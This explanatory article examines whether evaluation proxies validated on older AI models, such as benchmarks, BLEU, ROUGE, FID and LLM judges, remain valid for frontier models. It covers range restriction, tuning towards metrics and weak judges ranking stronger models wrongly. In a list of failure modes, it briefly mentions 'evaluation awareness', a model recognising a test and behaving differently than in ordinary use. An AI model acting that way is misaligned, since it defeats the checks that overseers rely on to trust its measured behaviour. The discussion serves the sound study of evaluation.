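# Whether evaluation proxies validated on earlier AI models hold for frontier models

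## What an evaluation proxy is and how a new model can invalidate it

An evaluation proxy is a cheap measure that people use in place of the quantity they want to know about an AI system. People who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on proxies because direct measurement is slow and expensive. Experts have to read thousands of answers, or volunteers have to spend weeks in a laboratory. Automatic tests can also be slow and expensive. The maker of a new model now routinely reports scores on 40 or more benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) and runs many of them repeatedly during development. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

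Careful researchers check a proxy against the real quantity before relying on it, but they can only use the models that exist at the time. People often keep using the proxy on newer models, which are stronger and are built and trained differently. Whether the original check still holds for a new model is an empirical question.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose an online shop uses a chatbot to answer its customers. The manager wants to know what share of the chatbot's replies the shop's experienced staff would accept. This share is the target quantity. Measuring it directly means paying staff to read a thousand replies from every chatbot the shop considers buying, so the manager has a second language model mark the replies and uses its marks as a proxy for the staff's judgments.

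Before trusting the marks, the manager runs one expensive check, in which staff and the marker both score replies from eight chatbots. The two sets of scores agree closely. The eight chatbots are the validation models, and the staff's scores are the ground-truth labels. All eight are between poor and fairly good, and they answer without a long stretch of reasoning first. Models of these kinds and strengths make up the validated range, meaning the range in which someone has shown that the proxy tracks the target quantity.

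A year later a ninth chatbot comes out, and the marker gives it 94%. How much the manager learns from this score depends on how similar the ninth chatbot is to the other eight.

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language-model benchmarks, along with narrower ones such as criterion validity, which is whether a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. The shop's comparison is a small study of criterion validity. Some well-known benchmarks do poorly on such comparisons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ-accuracy, is meant to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models is closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. The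 correlations suggest but don't prove that the score follows reasoning ability. If it does, the next model that reasons better will look less biased whether or not it is.

### Why a validation does not carry over by itself

The manager's finding is a finding about eight chatbots. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point in a line of logic:

M(F) ∧ A → I

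Here F is a set of models, M(F) is the measurements on them, I is the conclusion we want to draw, and A is the extra assumptions needed for I to follow from M(F). In the shop, M(F) is the agreement between staff and marker on eight chatbots, and I is the claim that staff would accept about 94% of the ninth chatbot's replies. A is the assumption that the ninth resembles the eight in whatever made the marker accurate. Having staff read ten times as many replies from the same eight chatbots would make M(F) more precise but would not provide any more support for A.

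König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, reach the same conclusion about a related shortcut, training small models to predict how a large one will turn out. Experiments on small models alone cannot settle whether a result holds at full size, so someone has to run the larger experiment.

Using a proxy on models like those it was validated on is interpolation, while using it on models outside that range, usually stronger ones, is extrapolation. Few papers separate the two as clearly as *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Of the 548 model configurations it took from a public leaderboard, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks under study, and the paper confines its main claims to those 96.

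Some proxies are fitted to the results of earlier models. One family of methods estimates a full benchmark score from a small selection of questions, called a core set. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes how these methods first choose the questions using the answers of some source models (30 in one main experiment), then fit a formula that predicts a model's full score from its results on those questions. The paper's own method avoids redundant questions. If the source models nearly always got two questions both right or both wrong, it tends to leave one out. If a new model can answer only one of the two, the formula can't detect the difference, because it doesn't use results on omitted questions.

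### Five ways the likeness can fail

1. The new model is stronger than any validation model. The shop's marker may be unable to tell an excellent reply from a good one, and König and colleagues cite recent work in which core-set estimates failed for the best-performing models.
2. The new model makes different kinds of error, because its architecture or its training differs. A marker that caught the clumsy mistakes of older chatbots may pass a fluent reply that cites a refund rule the shop does not have.
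3. The developer trained the model on the proxy, or towards it, so that the score rises faster than the target quantity. König and colleagues report a range of evidence that developers increasingly tune the training data of newer models to resemble benchmark tasks.
4. The test settings date from older models. A token budget, for instance, caps how much text a model may produce, and a cap that never troubled the older models can cut off a newer one that reasons at length before it answers.
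5. The model reacts to being tested. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test as a test, may behave differently there than in ordinary use.

These can push the score in different directions. A short token budget makes a model look worse, while training towards the proxy makes it look better. An unfamiliar kind of error can raise or lower the score. Settings alone can also have a sizable effect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that changing the harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and collects its answers, can move a benchmark score by more than 5 points. In their data, nearly a quarter of the pairwise comparisons between models had a gap smaller than 5 points.

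### Newer, stronger and different

A model's release date, its strength and the way it was built can vary separately, though people often say "newer models" when they mean stronger ones or ones built differently. A small, cheap model released last week may well be weaker than last year's flagship. A model that reasons before answering may earn the same score as an older model that does not, but fail on quite different questions.

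In Zhu's data, a model's release date only partly predicts its general strength. A single general factor, a statistical summary of what the twelve benchmarks have in common, accounted for 74.5% of their shared variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505), which is a strong trend. The factor comes from benchmark scores, so "strength" here means strength at benchmarks.

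Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the three separately. Their method, BenchPress, predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, using a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that is about 23% full. Its error varied about forty-fold across models, and they investigated why.

BenchPress predicted higher-scoring models more accurately than lower-scoring ones, and reasoning models more accurately than the rest. But deleting from the table every model whose scores closely tracked the target model's (a correlation of at least 0.95) made the predictions worse. Deleting the other models from the target's company had no statistically significant effect, so sharing a developer is a poor guide to whether two models are alike. BenchPress also predicted the newest third of the models better from the middle third by release date than from the oldest third.

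The seemingly encouraging result on strength comes from interpolation, so it may not extend to proxies at the frontier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a strong model's scores but left equally strong models in the table, whereas a model stronger than all earlier ones would have no equally strong models to be compared with.

Their closest test of real extrapolation still went fairly well. For each of 27 models, they gave the method five of the model's scores and predicted the rest using only models released earlier. The median error was 4.83 points. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the pooled measure counts the revealed scores as errors of zero, and the 27 models stop at GPT-5.1, short of the newest in the table. But the result does suggest that a few measurements on a new model can make up for considerable differences between it and earlier models.

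### Range restriction

A proxy can also appear to fail on frontier models even though nothing about it has changed, because a correlation shrinks when the models being compared are all nearly alike. This effect is called range restriction.

Say that true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models (the standard deviation is a measure of spread, roughly the typical distance from the average). The proxy reports true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the noise is independent of quality, the correlation between proxy and quality is the spread of quality divided by the spread of the proxy:

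r = 10 / √(10² + 3²) = 10 / 10.44 ≈ 0.96

Now take only the top models, whose quality varies by 1 point. The noise is still 3:

r = 1 / √(1² + 3²) = 1 / 3.16 ≈ 0.32

The proxy's error is still 3 points, but the models are now closer together in quality, which lowers the correlation. Someone who saw only the two correlations would conclude that the proxy had stopped working. The table adds two more cases and shows how often the proxy puts two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming that quality and noise are both normally distributed.

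| Spread of true quality (points) | Noise in the proxy (points) | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 91% |

The third row shows a proxy with twice the noise of the original, yet its correlation across the whole field is 0.86, far higher than the original's 0.32 among the top models. Correlations from groups with different spreads are not comparable. The last row shows that ordering the top models as reliably as the whole field would require cutting the noise to 0.3 points, a tenth of its original level. Where the noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, that would take a hundred times as many questions.

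The problem is an old one in education. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants, of whom the best 20% won a place. The entrance test correlated 0.57 with later success among all applicants but 0.40 among those admitted, even after correcting for a separate distortion caused by selecting on test and school grades together. The paper cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it orders the people it let in. The simplest formula for recovering the full correlation assumes that errors are equally large in the selected group and the full one, which is in doubt for an AI proxy at the frontier.

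Research on automatic summaries has found the same effect. ROUGE scores a machine's summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) compared only pairs of systems whose scores were as close as they usually are in practice, and their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near 0. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) narrows the comparison step by step to the best systems, and on two datasets the correlation falls and then turns negative. Range restriction can pull a correlation towards zero, but a negative value must come from either chance, which is likely enough with a handful of systems, or a real fault in the metric. On another dataset, several metrics correlated better with human judgement among the top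 systems than among all of them.

People can also blame a narrow range of scores for a missing correlation when a simpler explanation would do. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.72 between a coding benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 models, and says it isn't visible among models from before 2025 because their coding scores span a narrow range. But those scores spanned about 32 points, not much less than the later models' range of about 39. The simpler explanation is that there were only five older models, and a sample that small can fail to show almost any correlation.

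Without a formal test of the validated range, the proxy's error in points is a better measure to track than its correlation. The error stays the same when scores span a narrower range and grows when the proxy gets worse.

### Right order, wrong level

A proxy can get the order of models wrong or their level wrong, and one error does not imply the other. If the shop's marker gave every chatbot 12 points too few, its correlation with the staff's scores would not change and every ranking would be correct, but all the scores would be wrong. A validation that reports only a correlation cannot detect this error.

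The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019, following the original procedure, and ran existing models on it. The models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the old photographs, but their ranking did not change. The gap was smaller for the more recent and more accurate models, whereas one would expect it to be larger if years of tuning towards the old test set had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how good a model is.

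BenchPress shows a mild form of the opposite pattern. Its predicted scores are off by a median of 4.6 points, close enough to tell roughly where a model stands. But it orders only 83.8% of pairs of models correctly on a typical benchmark, rising to 92.1% for pairs at least 5 points apart. Models near the top of a leaderboard are often separated by less than 5 points, so a prediction accurate enough to place a model in the top group may be useless for identifying which model in that group scores highest.

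Which error matters depends on the decision. The shop is choosing between chatbots, so it needs the proxy to rank them correctly. A safety team that must add safeguards to any model scoring above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge needs the scores themselves to be accurate. If its proxy ranked every model correctly but gave scores 12 points too low, the team would record a true score of 85 as 73 and release the model without safeguards.

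## Scores for translations, summaries and images when the kind of system changed

Machine translation has the longest record of researchers using a proxy on systems unlike those it was validated on. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, a proxy for translation quality as people judge it. BLEU compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations of the same text, called references. Translation software at the time either applied dictionaries and grammar rules written by people or chose likely phrases using statistics from bilingual texts. Researchers kept computing BLEU as neural networks largely replaced both methods by the late 2010s, and they still did so as large language models took over much of the translation.

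### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU compares sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence counts no more often than a reference contains it. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP) that lowers the score of short translations:

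BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the translation has c words and the reference r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Suppose the reference reads "The minister will not attend the meeting because of the dispute." Translation A is identical except that it leaves out "not". Translation B reads "The minister will stay away from the meeting because of the dispute."

| | Translation A (wrong) | Translation B (right) |
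|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 10 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| Two-word sequences | 8 of 9 | 7 of 11 |
| Three-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| Four-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 3 of 9 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.90 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.53 |

BLEU can give a higher score to a translation that reverses the meaning than to a correct one that uses synonyms, because it has no list of synonyms and a missing "not" lowers the score no more than a missing "the".

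In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated how many ways a translation can be scrambled without lowering its BLEU score. One can cut it between any two neighbouring words that don't form a matching pair and shuffle the pieces, so a translation of k words with b matching pairs has at least (k − b)! orderings that score as well. One sentence from a 2005 test had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8! = 40,320 orderings, most of them gibberish. The number shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference.

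Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, so scoring errors on single sentences can average out, but they do so fairly only if the systems differ from the reference translations in similar ways. According to Callison-Burch and colleagues, the original validation showed that BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems agreed with people's ranking, and that its scores distinguished human translations from machine ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then compared BLEU with human ratings in its yearly evaluations of translation from Chinese and Arabic.

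### A rule-based system among statistical ones

In NIST's 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth of seven on BLEU. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems trained on the same bilingual texts, most of them also tuned to maximise BLEU.

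With all seven entries included, BLEU explained 14% of the variation (R² = 0.14) in the judges' ratings of adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content a translation conveyed. Without the edited entry, it explained 87%. For fluency, the figures were 0.2% with that entry and 74% without it. One point can greatly change a correlation based on only seven, and the edited entry was partly human work, so this result alone provides little evidence about new kinds of translation system.

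Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test. They compared Systran, a commercial rule-based system, with two statistical systems that they built for French-to-English translation from records of the European Parliament. They trained one on the full 14–15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be slightly above Systran's. They computed BLEU on 2,000 sentence pairs, and three judges rated 300 sentences from each system. The judges rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied.

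This is an example of the second failure listed in the previous section, in which a new system behaves differently from earlier ones. The statistical systems had learned their phrasing from the same parliamentary records that supplied the references, so their translations probably shared more word sequences with the references, regardless of quality. Systran did not have this advantage. The experiment covers only three systems and can't separate the effect of Systran's architecture from the effect of its unfamiliarity with parliamentary language.

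*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) draws on Ehud Reiter's review of English and German results from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people rate the translations of competing systems. BLEU's agreement with the ratings was low in most years from 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems competed and got low BLEU scores. Few rule-based systems were left by 2016. Most entries in the three years before the paper were neural, and most metrics correlated highly with human ratings of them. BLEU's agreement with people seems to have recovered once most systems were again of one kind, so the arrival of a new architecture did not by itself make BLEU unreliable.

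### How a bad system flatters a metric

A single very bad system can also make a metric's correlation with human ratings misleadingly high. Suppose people rate four good systems 71, 72, 73 and 74, while a metric gives them 32, 34, 31 and 33. The correlation is zero. Adding a terrible system with a human rating of 50 and a metric score of 10 raises the correlation across all five to 0.99, but the metric still doesn't help anyone choose among the four good ones.

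Mathur and colleagues tested how outlier systems affected metrics' correlations with human ratings in the 2019 WMT results. They removed systems whose human scores were more than 2.5 units from the median, using a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. BLEU's correlation fell in ten of the twelve language pairs that had such outliers and rose in the other two. It fell from 0.97 to 0.81 for English to German, where two of 22 systems were removed, and from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source text, fell the most, from 0.92 to −0.01 for English to German.

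Correlations fell less for newer metrics that use neural networks to compare meanings. For English to German, ESIM still correlated at 0.93 and YiSi-1 at 0.92 without the outliers. All three metrics had looked about equally good with the outliers included.

It is less clear how well metrics rank the very best systems. The organisers of the 2019 evaluation reported that in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation with human ratings fell towards zero or below as they narrowed the comparison to the top four systems. Mathur and colleagues repeated the exercise with a moving window of four systems, starting at the bottom of the ranking. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Correlations varied this much at every level of quality, so four systems are too few to show whether metrics get worse at the top. The narrower range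 of quality among the systems compared could account for much of the apparent decline.

Comparing pairs of systems avoids relying on a single correlation, and it is closer to how researchers use BLEU. Across the 2019 language pairs, when two systems' BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 points, people saw no significant difference in quality more than half the time. Published papers typically claimed progress based on gains of 1 or 2 points. When the scores differed by 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the system pairs were of similar quality. When the scores did not differ significantly, people preferred one of the two systems in half the cases.

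### ROUGE and summaries by GPT-3

ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries, but its usual versions put more weight on recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that also appear in the machine's text. For the minister's sentence, translation A contains 8 of the reference's 10 two-word sequences and B contains 7, so the wrong translation again scores higher. Good summaries can vary even more than good translations, because two good summaries of the same article may select different facts.

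GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, brought a different problem from the near-zero correlation that Deutsch and colleagues found among systems with similar scores. Earlier summarisers had learned from thousands of reference summaries and picked up their length, style and choice of facts, while GPT-3 could summarise an article from an instruction alone.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3's summaries of news articles with those of specially trained models. People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE scored them lower. Metrics that use no reference summary were also unreliable. Range restriction cannot explain this result, since people saw a clear difference and ROUGE ranked the systems in the opposite order. Much as in the Systran case, the likely reason is that the specially trained models had learned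 to write like the reference summaries, which raises their ROUGE scores.

### FID and diffusion models

A newly generated image has no reference to match, so the usual proxy, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed it in 2017, when the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real photographs.

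FID works in three steps. A network called Inception, which its developers trained to classify photographs, first turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, or features. One then calculates the average of each feature over the real images and over the generated ones, along with how the features vary together. Finally, a formula measures the distance between the two sets:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^(1/2))

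μᵣ and μ₉ are the lists of average feature values for the real and the generated images, Σᵣ and Σ₉ are the covariance matrices, which show how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. The formula treats the features as normally distributed, so two sets of images with the same averages and covariances get a distance of zero, however much they differ in other ways.

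With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages of real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the feature responds to fine texture, and real photographs have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A GAN's images have an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 12, so its FID is 1² + 2² = 5. A second generator's images have an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 10, so its FID is 4² = 16. If people hardly notice this texture but do notice that the GAN's faces are lopsided, they will prefer the second generator, even though its FID is worse.

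Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, overtook GANs in the early 2020s. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected human judgements of how realistic generated images looked, across many kinds of generator and several image collections, and compared them with 17 metrics. People judged images from the best diffusion models highly realistic, but FID and other common metrics did not reflect this, and FID in effect underrated diffusion models.

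Stein and colleagues traced the problem to the network that supplies the features. They tested other networks and found that what a network encodes about an image depends strongly on its training. Inception learned to sort photographs into categories, and a picture's overall plausibility may matter little for that task. DINOv2, which learned from images without category labels, allowed a much richer evaluation. Researchers could therefore keep the distance formula and replace only the features. But the new features have also been validated only on certain kinds of image generator, and the next kind may not be among them.

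Better features would not enable FID to detect copying. The formula compares the generated and real images only as whole sets, so a generator that copied a representative set of real photographs would have an almost perfect FID. Stein and colleagues also found that generators memorise training images on small, simple collections such as CIFAR-10, though not necessarily on larger ones such as ImageNet.

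### Learned metrics on translations by language models

Many newer translation metrics learn from human ratings instead of counting shared words. COMET22, for example, is a neural network that takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation as input. Its developers trained it largely on ratings of translations from WMT's 2017 to 2019 rounds, before large language models were strong translators. COMETKiwi22 is similar but uses no reference.

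In WMT's 2025 round, most of the 36 submitted systems used language models, and the organisers added translations from 24 other language models and online services. They first ranked all the systems automatically, combining several learned metrics and, for most languages, language models acting as judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), released in August, warned that this ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking, in which a system drafts several translations and an automatic metric selects one.

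The human ratings supported the warning. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with human raters, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. The paper suggests that Shy-hunyuan-MT did so well in the automatic ranking because its developers had trained it using two metrics from the same families as those in the ranking. Other systems also dropped after human evaluation, and at least some of them had used metrics in training or re-ranking. Tuning towards the proxy is therefore a better explanation for the gap between the automatic and human results than the change to language models.

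For translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, the automatic ranking failed almost completely. The four systems with the best automatic scores all received less than 4 out of 100 from human raters, while GPT-4.1, with a much worse automatic score, received 77. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and metrics that estimate quality without a reference typically have no information about which language the user asked for.

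The automatic ranking matched human ratings much more closely for most language pairs. For English to Icelandic, the same five systems came top in both rankings, although Shy-hunyuan-MT fell from first in the automatic ranking to fourth in the human one. Human raters placed it in a tie for first on English to Italian and English to Korean.

The human ratings used as ground truth also contain errors, so some disagreement between metric and rater is the rater's fault. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but at only 0.23 for English to Chinese. A translation researcher who re-examined the Serbian ratings found that raters had penalized some translations heavily and inconsistently just for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

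Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested individual metrics on the same translations. Their main measure for ranking systems, soft pairwise accuracy, is based on how closely a metric matches human ratings on which system in each pair is better and how certain the difference is. A score of 1 means full agreement. They repeated the test using only systems whose developers were unlikely to have tuned them on metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The averages below cover 14 language pairs.

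| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of meaning to the reference) | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF (shared character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-src (sees only the source text) | 0.509 | 0.495 |

Sentinel-src predicts a translation's quality from the source text alone, so its score shows roughly what an uninformative metric gets. COMETKiwi22 scored barely higher, and removing the tuned systems hardly helped. Tuning accounts for all of COMET22's deficit relative to BLEU, a formula from 2002, since the two metrics were level once the tuned systems were removed.

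Language-model translations may not be why learned metrics did poorly in the 2025 test. The test also used deliberately difficult texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages, and Lavie and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause. BLEU's score also doesn't show that it can separate the best systems. In English to Icelandic, the systems' human scores ran from 10.5 to 77.6, and systems that far apart are easier to order.

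The metrics did worse at catching outright failures. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify translations with a human score below 10, using the best cut-off for that metric. They used F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms. For English to Serbian, the F1 score was 86% for a second human rater, 42% for COMET22 and 18% for BLEU.

Reference translations have become a weak point as systems improve, because once a system translates better than the reference, an output closer to the reference can be a worse translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 14 language pairs where it reached the top group. BLEU's agreement with human raters was 0.15 lower in the three language pairs with the weakest references than in the five with the strongest. For several language-model judges that used no reference, agreement was higher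 in the three pairs with the weakest references, by up to 0.20.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a new metric under which translations that people had post-edited have an average rank of 1.3, against 13.3 for those people wrote from scratch. The metric may be giving better ranks to more polished text, but only human ratings can confirm that. The next human results are due soon, as WMT (2026) has scheduled its conference for 28–29 October.

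### Are metrics still good for comparing similar systems?

Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system, for comparing systems that use similar methods, and for tuning a system's settings until someone found a better measure. They advised against using it to compare systems that work in radically different ways. They also suggested that researchers re-examine earlier work on word meaning and grammar that had failed to raise BLEU, in case it had improved translations after all.

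The 2005 results support their case for using BLEU to compare similar systems, since BLEU explained 87% of the variation in adequacy among the six statistical entries. The later agreement on neural systems at WMT also supports it. But small differences in score are unreliable even between systems built with similar methods. When Mathur and colleagues repeated their pairwise comparison using only neural systems from researchers, they found the same pattern of errors.

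From 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by about 3 BLEU points for an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction. A gap of only 0.87 points gives an 80% chance that BLEU's own significance test comes out positive. A gap between those two figures will often pass the statistical test even though raters see no reliable improvement. The 3-point threshold is pooled across 14 language pairs, so the figure for any one pair may be quite different.

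The advice on tuning has held up less well. Most of the statistical systems in 2005 were tuned on BLEU, yet BLEU still ranked them well, perhaps because tuning had raised their scores by similar amounts. In 2025 only some developers had tuned their systems on the metrics, and those systems gained an advantage that human raters did not confirm. Lavie and colleagues now caution developers against evaluating versions of a system with any metric used in training it.

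## Language models as judges of newer and stronger models

The metric that agreed best with human raters in the 2025 translation results was GPT-4.1 acting as a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answer or picks the better of two. Researchers use judges well beyond translation, because a judge can grade work such as an essay or a travel plan without a reference text to compare it with. But when a company releases a model stronger than all earlier ones, any judge other than the new model itself is weaker than the model it grades.

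### How researchers validated GPT-4 as a judge

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human readers. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, after writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, the model has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

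Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1 and three open models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also compared the answers, seeing each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. On the opening questions, GPT-4 and the human both picked a winner in only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

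Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. People choosing between two frontier models are usually comparing a closely matched pair, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models, so it was validated as a judge only on its own answers and those of weaker models.

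Zheng and colleagues also looked for systematic faults in the judges. When they showed the judges two similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude v1 24%. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, and Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91%. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, but the data were too few to establish that it favoured itself.

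### How a better model can get a lower score

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge weaker than the models it marks can rank them in exactly the wrong order.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with two possible answers each, the judge answers 80 correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 15 more. Nobody has an answer key, so the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the key.

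A model matches the judge's answer key when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer. Model A shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, and model B shares 5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (true score) | 85 | 95 |
| Matches where both are right | 80 | 80 |
| Matches where both are wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Score by the judge's answers | 95 | 85 |
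| Judge bias | +10 | −10 |

A model loses a point each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes. Model B corrects more of them, so it gets the lower score.

The last row shows the judge bias, which is the average score from the judge minus the true score. It depends on three quantities. Let b be the model's true score, p the share of its correct answers that the judge passes, and q the share of its wrong answers that the judge fails. Then

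JB = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge passes, and the second counts correct answers that it fails. The difference is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 for model A and 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 for model B. If the bias were the same for all models, it would not change their ranking, but here it differs between models.

Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, since a stronger model usually gets wrong a few questions that a weaker one gets right. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that better image classifiers do mostly succeed where worse ones do. They also tried the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, to grade the ten models that topped a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

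In both the example and the MMLU test, the judge grades by producing its own answer to the question. A judge that reads the model's answer might recognize that the answer is better than its own, but it might also accept a mistake that is stated confidently.

### How much an agreement rate guarantees

In the example, the judge grades 80% of each model's answers correctly. Validation studies usually report this figure, called the agreement rate, but readers can't tell from it that the judge ranks the two models in the wrong order.

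Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement rate r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. With 85% agreement, one model could gain up to 15 points and another could lose up to 15. That agreement rate by itself therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by two or three points, so guaranteeing their order would require about 99% agreement for every model compared.

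This is a worst case. A judge with far lower agreement can still rank models well if its errors don't depend on which model it is marking. Suppose a judge marks the 100 questions with 60% accuracy and makes its mistakes at random. Model A's expected score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 15 = 57, and model B's is 59. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, so detecting it takes many more questions, but the order is correct. Dorner and colleagues simulated such a judge on MMLU and found that it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

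A judge can also have a high agreement rate without catching any errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 95% of the time. Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging p and q instead, which gives such a judge 50%, the same as a coin toss.

### Correcting the judge with a few ground-truth labels

An evaluator can measure a judge's bias on a new model and subtract it. Statisticians call the standard method prediction-powered inference (PPI). The judge scores a large number of the new model's answers, N, and experts also score a small number, n. The estimate of the true score is

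θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

Here s̃ is the judge's score for an answer (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and s is the expert's. The first term is the judge's average score over the large sample. The second is the average difference between the expert's and the judge's scores on the answers that both scored.

Suppose the judge passes 85% of model B's answers in a large sample. Experts then check 200 other answers and find 190 correct, but the judge passes only 170 of the same 200. The correction is (190 − 170)/200, or 10 points. Adding this to the judge's 85% gives an estimate of 95%.

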